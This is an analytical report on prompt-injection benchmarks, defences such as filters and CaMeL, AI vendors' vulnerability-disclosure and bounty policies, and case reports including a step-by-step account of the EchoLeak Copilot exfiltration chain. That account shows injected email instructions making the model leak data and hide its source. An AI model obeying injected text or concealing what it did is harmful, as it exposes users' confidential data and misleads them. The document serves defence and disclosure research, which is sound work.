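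Filters against prompt injection can interfere much more with ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without the filter, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced this to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks did without the filter.

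### Success after repeated attempts

Even an unreliable attack can succeed if the attacker keeps trying, so some vendors publish the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Several of these figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes. The attacks in the benchmark come from public competitions.

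Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced results from July. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the best model from another company), and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives 4.8% for the same Opus 5. This does not necessarily mean Opus 5 had become weaker, because the test set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic's misuse filters now passed some requests to an older model during the test. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15.

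The ranking of models can depend on the test. OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection produced average attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for its sibling Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna was the most resistant of the three in those tests but the least resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, where its attack success rate was 43.9% after 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

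Because that benchmark uses fixed attacks, Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an attack program that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios, with earlier Claude models as targets. In the coding tests, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's September results cover two versions of the program, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The filter is an extra check for injected instructions in tool output before the model acts on it.

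| Model | Earlier attacker, no filter | Earlier attacker, filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

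Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the earlier attacker but almost defenceless against the stronger one. The filter greatly reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but the stronger attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. Such a filter therefore helps a good deal against someone who gets one attempt, but much less against someone who gets 200.

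Anthropic considers the stronger version a useful stress test, but one that gives the attacker unrealistic advantages. Real attackers usually do not know the exact deployment they are targeting, and each attempt increases their chance of being detected.

The same tests revealed a side effect of Anthropic's other filters. When a filter against hacking blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the product can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, but the hacking filter probably made prompt injection easier in this test. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

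Results also vary with the kind of work. In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. Newer models do much better on this kind of work. In Anthropic's screen-control tests in September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1.

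Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. The assistant's standing instructions told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files or run commands because of anything in an email. Willison thinks the result fits other signs that training against prompt injection is working. The challenge is weaker evidence than a controlled test because the participants' skill is unknown, but it did test a complete assistant.

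A model that resists injected text may still comply with malicious requests from its user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that the company reported, but it refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than the other models compared.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

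The measures so far all depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. Ordinary program code can instead limit what happens when the model fails. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from the models, adapting its approach over hundreds of rounds and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Program code that checked each answer before the user received it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

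A program can easily search an answer for a secret it has been given. It would have more trouble recognising a confidential email that the model had paraphrased, so this kind of check does not protect everything an assistant can read.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits how the assistant can use its tools. Suppose the user of the travel-expense assistant asks it to find a hotel invoice in the mailbox and submit a claim. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and submit the claim. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Ordinary code then runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source. The code uses these labels to check each tool call against a policy when the call is made (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

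Hidden text in the invoice may still fool the second model, but that model cannot add a step to the program. The policy can also forbid sending anything from the mailbox to an address that the user did not supply. Unlike the filters and retrained models above, this protection holds however the attacker words the text, as long as the policy is right and the code enforces it correctly.

The guarantee is limited to what the policy covers. If the invoice contains a false amount, the assistant may still submit it, because the user asked it to submit the amount on the invoice. Someone also has to write a suitable policy for every tool. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows and recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

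The design also makes the assistant less flexible, because it has to plan its steps before it reads the untrusted material. If a hotel bill was rejected, the ordinary travel-expense assistant could look up the company's spending limits and try again. With CaMeL, the original program has to include steps for handling the rejection, or the assistant has to stop and ask the user. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" fits the design even less well, because the untrusted email would supply the steps.

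The tasks that need this flexibility seem to be the most exposed to attack. *AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much the user left for the assistant to decide. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully. A fixed plan may therefore protect routine tasks with little loss of usefulness, but vendors may have to choose between usefulness and protection for the open-ended tasks that make agents attractive.

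Some designs try to keep more flexibility by letting a model help write the rules. Progent, for example, enforces its rules with ordinary code but can use a language model to update them. Its developers attacked that model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). These rates are low, but they were again measured against particular attacks, and a better attacker might raise them.

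When a vendor says it has fixed a flaw, the finder needs to know what changed. A retrained filter or model may stop many attacks similar to the reported one, but the vendor has to keep testing it against new ones. Only a limit enforced outside the model can rule out a particular harm, though the model's underlying weakness remains.

### From a test to a deployed product

An attack's success rate in the laboratory can overstate the danger of a real product. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini without the additional safeguards Google adds to it. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, but none did with the product's strongest protections. Services outside the product may also hinder an attacker. During the challenge Willison describes, Google suspended the assistant's email account because it was receiving too many messages.

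The rate can also understate the danger. Anthropic had generated the browser attacks against an older model, so the rate of zero does not measure how well Fable 5.1 and its safeguards resist new attacks developed against them. The Gemini tests mostly covered text and a single extra tool call, while a real attacker might use an image or several tools in turn. A deployer may also have connected the assistant to tools that no test included.

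Small differences in settings can also affect test results. Anthropic disclosed that some results in its earlier system cards were wrong because an error in Gray Swan's tests left the models' extended reasoning on in runs labelled as having it off. If specialists can mislabel a setting in a controlled test, a deployer should be cautious about assuming that a published figure applies to its own configuration.

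These tests also leave out most of the work of responding to a report. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a filter needed, not how long a vendor would take to notice an attack, reproduce it, train the filter, check it for false alarms and release it. The longer this takes during a live exploit, the more users the attacker reaches.

Finally, a success rate usually counts every success equally, whether the attacker steals a passport number or changes a calendar entry. Deployers also cannot use it to predict how many people will attack the product, which depends on what the assistant can reach, what an attacker could gain, and whether an easier target is available.

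## Surveys of what AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

Before a vendor fixes a reported problem, its staff have to agree that it is a flaw. Many vendors publish rules on which reports they accept. These rules often also cover whether finders get paid, how long they have to keep quiet, and whether the vendor promises not to sue. The rules for generative models vary widely, partly because people disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in one.

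Suppose an AI office assistant can read an employee's email, open the employee's files and send messages. A stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with one of the files attached. Nearly everyone would want the vendor to act, but the main sides in the dispute would give different advice about what the finder should report and what should stay secret.

### Flaw, demonstration or leak

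The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many reports about AI systems do not fit this definition, such as evidence that a model is biased against a group its auditors never examined. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a wider category, the "flaw", which is unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope that the maker has defined. Makers would define these in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for. Accepted flaws would go into a public catalogue modelled on CVE, and disputed reports would go to an independent panel. CVE already allows appeals. For example, a finder who disagrees with the Apache Software Foundation about a vulnerability in its software can take the case to MITRE, which manages the programme.

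The leak would count as a flaw, since an office assistant isn't meant to send private files to strangers. The vendor might reply that all models make occasional mistakes. Cattell and colleagues accept that some mistakes matter only in large numbers, but hold that others are unacceptable even once, and a leak of confidential files could well be one of those.

Their definition gives the vendor a lot of influence, because the vendor writes the model card. If the card warned that the assistant may follow instructions in emails, the vendor could argue that the leak was not unexpected. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be implicit, so the leak would count as a flaw if it broke an unwritten rule against sending files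 to strangers.

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury objects to vendors asking researchers to report each successful prompt injection privately. Bargury argues that prompt injection can't be fixed, so blocking one prompt does little, and another that works often turns up the same day. Calling the first one "fixed" would then give users false confidence. Bargury attributes the risk to how much power the vendor chose to give the agent, and says organisations can't judge that choice without vivid examples of what could go wrong.

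On this view a successful injection is a demonstration, and researchers should handle it like malware. Security companies publicly share a new malicious program's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that every defender can recognise it. Nobody reports each one privately to Microsoft or Apple. Bargury still sees a use for private disclosure, because vendors can make risky choices without realising it, but wants the report to focus on the agent's architecture. In the example, the finder would report that the assistant can read strangers' email, open private files and send messages without approval. The vendor can change that combination of abilities regardless of what the email said.

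The advice about architecture fits the laboratory evidence, in which limits outside the model held up much better than attempts to make the model resist. The comparison with malware is weaker. Defenders can recognise a malicious program from its hash without sharing the program itself. But changing one word of an email changes its hash, so defenders would have to share the text, which is the working attack. Malware samples also tend to come from attacks already under way, whereas a researcher may be the only person who knows a particular injection. And one example can help a vendor more than Bargury allows, as Peng and colleagues found when they trained a filter from single examples. Immediate publication therefore seems most defensible when the vendor has decided to leave the dangerous combination in place, because a short embargo still protects users if the vendor is about to remove it.

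A third position is that only the outcome matters. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe it as the view that a command leaking sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or by injecting text into a language model. On this view, the stranger's email is plainly a vulnerability, and the vendor can accept it without a new category or policy, and without anyone having to decide whether the model is defective.

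This test is the easiest to apply, but it gives less help after the vendor accepts the report, because it doesn't determine how often the attack has to work or when the vendor can call the vulnerability fixed. It also leaves out most jailbreaks, because the user doesn't touch anyone else's data. Supporters of the outcome view may reasonably regard jailbreaks as a safety problem for other staff, but someone still has to receive reports of them.

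The disagreement is sharper if the email only gets the assistant to write a misleading summary. Cattell and colleagues would call this a flaw if it happened reliably enough, and Bargury would call it another demonstration. Under the outcome view, the answer depends on whether a misleading summary counts as a loss of integrity, which security staff usually take to mean tampering with data.

### What 264 vendors wrote in their policies

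To learn which of these views vendors follow, Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out those that merely put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each company's policy on the main bug bounty platforms, in a directory of security contact files, on the web and on the company's own site.

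They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies, or 36%. They acknowledge that they may have missed some channels, but a finder would probably miss them too. Another 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. About 16% had a policy for receiving reports but didn't pay for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. The share with no channel was highest among data science and machine-learning platforms, at 68%, compared with 8% among companies that provide models.

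Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 units. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816 out of a possible 1, so the categories were fairly clear. One researcher then coded the rest.

The table shows how many times policies declared some of the main classes in or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model or its secrets through its answers, and data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data.

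| Class of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Most vendors took no position, and only 14 of the policies' statements concern prompt injection, so one vendor changing its mind would move the acceptance rate by seven percentage points.

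Still, the pattern supports the outcome view. Vendors that mentioned unauthorised access to data always accepted it, but they were less consistent about prompt injection, which may be how the attacker got that access. The leaked file in the example fits both descriptions, so a finder would probably do better to report it as unauthorised access to an employee's files, with the injected email as the method, than as a prompt injection.

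Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws match the difficulties described earlier. Eight vendors mentioned a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five cited attacks they could not reproduce. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent.

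Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into broad profiles. They called 46 "proactive" because these vendors at least told finders what to do with AI reports. These ranged from nine with detailed guidance, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, to eight, including OpenAI at the time, that sent AI issues to a separate channel without rewards. Another 115 were "silent", and 103 were "restrictive". "Restrictive" is a little misleading, since 96 of those 103 had no reporting channel. The other seven explicitly refused AI reports, though one, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

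Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, yet the company patched one that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Of the companies whose policies didn't mention AI flaws, 49 used outside bounty platforms. Two of the largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have added categories for language-model flaws to their forms, so a finder can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor accepts it.

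Companies that mentioned AI also had more complete policies. Of these companies, 67% offered finders some form of safe harbour from legal action, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% committed to a response time, compared with 31%. Companies with experienced security teams are likely both to mention AI and to have more complete policies, so mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference.

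Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for conventional flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaws.

The survey dates quickly because companies often change their policies on AI. Using archived copies of the policies, the researchers found that seven companies changed their rules on AI in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. They date the first mention of AI to December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product, and the second to 2020, when Asana is supposed to have accepted prompt injection. The second date is doubtful because it is about two years before Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) repeat the main figures in a poster for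 the study without adding newer ones.

The researchers also compared the policies with about 320 reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably over-represents publicly visible harms and misses attacks that vendors quietly stopped. The gap still gives some support to Cattell and colleagues, whose wider category would let people report these harms. Piao and colleagues make a more limited recommendation, that vendors at least monitor safety problems and provide a separate way to report them.

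### Finding the right form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, coordinators and public databases, and found that reporting to even a single company can be confusing. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine provided for public disclosure and eight for coordination with other organisations. The number of required answers ranged from four on OpenAI's bug bounty form to as many as 20 on CISA's.

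People who receive reports told the researchers they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only CERT/CC and Google's bounty programme asked about this on their forms.

FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues designed, accepts every kind of flaw. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine what the form asks next. A researcher who had tried the stranger's email only on a test account would answer no, yes and no, and the form would then ask about malicious use. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the normal submission and explains where to report the material, because possessing or sending the evidence is a crime in some places.

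Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it was, so the designers required only six answers but left room for up to 30. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model named in the report.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They encountered ambiguous terms, questions without an "unknown" option and no space to explain uploaded files, and the designers fixed these problems. Such sessions are good for finding defects in a form, but they are weaker evidence that finders would choose it over existing ones, particularly as the people consulted were experts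 who had agreed to help.

A shared form also does not resolve the dispute over scope. FLARE-AI can deliver a jailbreak report to a company whose bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company can still decline to act on it.

### Scope and rewards at four companies

OpenAI's rules have changed since the survey. A July 2024 version of its security bounty rules excluded the content of model responses unless it had a further, directly verifiable effect on security. The company explained that model safety issues were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. In March 2026, it started a second bounty, for safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026). This bounty covers text from a third party that reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, so the stranger's email would now qualify.

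An attack has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for payment. This makes reports easier to check, because an attack that works half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row. It also excludes less reliable attacks, which can still be very useful to a criminal with many targets. The threshold is reasonable for deciding which reports to pay for, but it would be a poor measure of danger.

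OpenAI pays up to $7,500 under this programme, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top rewards are for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems, with clear suggestions for mitigation. This encourages the kind of report Bargury wants, with a usable suggestion such as "ask before attaching files" rather than "make the model ignore this email". Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, though OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

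Microsoft comes closest to writing the outcome view into its rules. Its severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if, as with the leaked file, it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, as with the misleading summary, Microsoft assesses the problem separately as a content issue, not a security vulnerability.

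SecurityWeek reported in February 2025 that Microsoft paid up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its Copilot assistants and up to $5,000 for moderate ones. Under the May 2026 rules for its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports of prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or of patterns for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. A finder may therefore receive no reward for a real, unfixed flaw. For a separate Copilot programme, Microsoft tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so they must work out whether the model or the product around it is at fault.

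Google used to divide reports between security and abuse. It defined an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that such risks are often inherent to the product, so Google may add protections against large-scale misuse without disabling the feature. Piao and colleagues took their title from this passage and read it as an admission that vendors ship products they can never fully fix. That reading may be too harsh, because the rules cover all kinds of products and describe mitigation as the remedy.

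In October 2025, Google started a bug bounty specifically for AI. A single panel checks each report against both the abuse and security tables and pays the higher amount, so finders no longer have to guess the right category to get the full reward. SecurityWeek reports maximum rewards of $15,000 for flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data from Google's flagship or standard AI products, and $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Bonuses can bring a reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Longpre and colleagues note that reports of content violations still go to other channels.

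Anthropic's rules are the least clear about the stranger's email. Its public bounty rules of May 2026 cover flaws in its infrastructure and code and exclude issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks. They don't mention prompt injection. A finder could argue that the leak is a failure of the code that lets the assistant send files, and Anthropic could answer that the model's response caused it. The rules do cover a related problem, ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic still accepts these reports but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is working on a broader fix.

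Anthropic rewards jailbreaks through a separate programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which finders must apply to join. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. That is more than any of the maximum rewards above for stealing a user's data, so a company that excludes jailbreaks from its general bounty may still consider them important. Finders can also sell ordinary jailbreaks to 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, which pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and lists models from Amazon and Anthropic among its targets.

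### Secrecy, response times and legal protection

OpenAI and Anthropic require finders to keep a flaw secret until the company agrees to publication. Under its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days of the report. In its policy on assigning CVEs, OpenAI (2025) offers to agree on a publication date once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation". The second condition is useful for prompt injection because it allows publication without a complete fix.

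Anthropic asks people who find a flaw not to tell anyone else it exists until Anthropic gives written permission. Read literally, this would stop a finder from warning the employer whose files the assistant can open. Anthropic's bounty rules set no deadline for giving permission, although they also refer finders to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Anthropic does set deadlines for other companies when it finds flaws in their software. Neither its bounty rules nor OpenAI's CVE policy provides for earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw.

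The jailbreak programme is stricter still, because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that prevents them from publishing even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. This is almost the reverse of what Bargury recommends. There is a fair case for the restriction when it covers biological weapons, since an altered version of a resolved jailbreak may still work and the possible harm is extreme. However, it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the fixes hold up.

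Anthropic leaves finders free to report similar flaws to other vendors. In its February 2025 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks them to send a separate report to each affected AI service.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and Anthropic promises to do so. Neither commits to a deadline for fixing flaws.

Both companies offer safe harbour to finders who act in good faith, follow the rules and do not make threats or demand payment. OpenAI's 2024 rules extend this to research on model behaviour, though the security bounty doesn't reward it. Anthropic's safe harbour covers vulnerability research that complies with its policy. Because that policy puts model behaviour out of scope, someone who tests jailbreaks without joining the special programme is less clearly protected. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide whether a finder acted in good faith.

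A vendor's promise not to take legal action binds only that vendor. Testing the stranger's email may involve a mail service, a file store and an employer's account, whose owners have made no such promise. OpenAI reminds finders that tests involving outside tools must comply with the terms of the companies that run those tools.

### How companies handle the reports

A company's staff can be more or less generous than its written rules; Cursor's were more generous. Many bounty rules leave the final decision to the company, so a finder can meet every published condition and still get nothing. Earlier research on bug bounties, reviewed by Piao and colleagues, found that finders often complain of slow replies, arguments over severity and little feedback. A survey of policies cannot measure any of this, and it also misses private bounties, internal testing and unannounced fixes. Some companies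 have refused reports of AI flaws, or paid for them without publishing an advisory.

Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounty, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to add a mitigation, similar to the rate in Google's other bounties, and the company paid more than $50,000 in total. The figures do not show how many of the rest were duplicates, mistakes, flaws that staff could not reproduce or flaws that Google chose to leave alone.

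Microsoft's totals are larger but even less specific. It awarded more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, but that sum covers all its products.

To compare how companies treat AI flaws, researchers would need to know the type of flaw in each report, the outcome, and how long the company took to reproduce and fix the flaw. Public vulnerability records are a poor substitute for this data. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour. It could therefore accept the report about the stranger's email, pay the finder and fix the product without creating a CVE.

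## Case reports of AI assistant flaws found before any known attack

Some researchers have published accounts of flaws they reported to AI vendors, including dates and the vendors' replies. These accounts are the best evidence of how vendors apply their written rules. The most detailed concern EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found the flaw in January 2025. It let a stranger steal a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee.

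### How EchoLeak worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files and chats, then gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Outsiders cannot open a company's Copilot, but they can email employees who use it, so their text may end up in the model's input next to confidential documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim's email got past each protection in turn.

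First, Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and covered many common workplace subjects, so that a wide range of ordinary questions would match part of it.

Microsoft relied on a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep such emails away from the language model. It missed this one because the instructions seemed to be meant for the employee. The language model then followed them, picking out the most sensitive information in its input and writing it into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address would send the data to the attacker, because a server can record every address requested from it.

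Copilot filtered links to outside sites out of its answers but missed some less common link formats. The researchers used one of these, then replaced the link with an image. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the employee no longer had to click anything.

Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser should have refused to fetch the image directly from it. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker.

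Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email also made Copilot omit the email as a source. The employee would have had little chance of working out what had happened.

Aim called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but must ask Copilot something that causes it to retrieve the email. This requirement offers little protection, because companies buy Copilot for employees to ask it questions.

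Only the classifier and the language model failed in ways specific to AI. The link filter, the list of permitted sites and the Teams service had conventional weaknesses that programmers could fix. Those fixes would protect the data only if there were no other way to send it out.

In a blog post about Ravia's, Willison (2025) writes that a dozen products had already had the same kind of flaw. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, is exposed to an attacker's text and can send data out. Aim proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for EchoLeak's central weakness, but Willison doubts that it needs a new name. If Willison is right, the embargo on EchoLeak kept one route into Copilot secret, but attackers already knew the general method.

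In the case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend a tighter content security policy and better filters. They also recommend separating the parts of the model's input and controlling access to data according to where text came from, so that an outsider's email cannot be used to access internal files. The last two measures would address the cause more directly but would require more changes to the product.

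### Five months under embargo

Aim's researchers took about three months to work out how Copilot operated, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. Gruss considered five months very slow for a flaw of this kind. One reason for the delay was that the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

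Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. It published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim published its findings, and told customers they did not need to do anything.

Aim could have published in April under a 90-day deadline, but it waited for a complete fix. The problems Microsoft found in May support that choice, because in April Aim would have been describing an attack that Microsoft had not fully blocked. The disadvantage was that other vendors had to wait five months for a warning. Gruss believed that their agents might have similar flaws, and hoped that publication would make those vendors "wake up".

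The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which makes its own assessments.

Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions in its Q&A that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting would have worked, Microsoft could have recommended it to cautious customers during the embargo without describing the attack. The recommendation would have helped attackers, but probably only a little, since Aim's specialists took a long time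 to develop the attack.

### Microsoft's statement that no customer was affected

Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had let it fix the flaw "before our customers were impacted". The company also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

The other sources that seem to confirm this add little independent evidence. Aim's accounts attribute the claim to Microsoft. Gruss, more cautiously, told Cybersecurity Dive by email only that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers. The CVE record, in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes a CISA assessment, made three days after the advisory, that lists exploitation as "none". This means that CISA knew of no attacks, but it doesn't show that the agency had searched for them.

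The claim therefore rests mainly on Microsoft's word. Microsoft was in a good position to know, because it ran Copilot, the mailboxes and the Teams service that would have carried the data out. An attack by the published route would have sent an unusual request through Teams, and Microsoft could have searched its records for such requests. But its public statement does not mention a search, so outsiders cannot tell which records it checked or how far back they went. The age of the records matters because the flaw may have existed for some time before Aim found it.

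After June, customers could do a little checking themselves by searching their mailboxes for emails like the one Ravia describes, but an attacker could have written a very different email or used a variation on the route. Quite likely nobody exploited EchoLeak, since Aim needed months of skilled work to find it. Still, a company that had kept trade secrets within Copilot's reach would have good reason to ask Microsoft what it had searched.

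### Three later cases

In the summer of 2026, security companies disclosed three more flaws that let an attacker steal data through an assistant. SearchLeak affected the business version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Another exposed users' chat histories in Grok, xAI's assistant. RovoBlast affected Rovo, an assistant from Atlassian, whose programs Jira and Confluence store companies' task lists and internal documents.

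| Case | Reported | Vendor's response | Published by finder | CVE | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | First fix attempted April 2025; complete by 11 June | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Date not given | Advisory on 4 June 2026; fixed before publication | 15 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | None known |
| Grok chat-history leak | June 2026 | Not fixed by 19 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | None known | None known |
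| RovoBlast | 4 November 2025 | Accepted 6 January 2026; fixed 8 July | July and August 2026 | None | None known |

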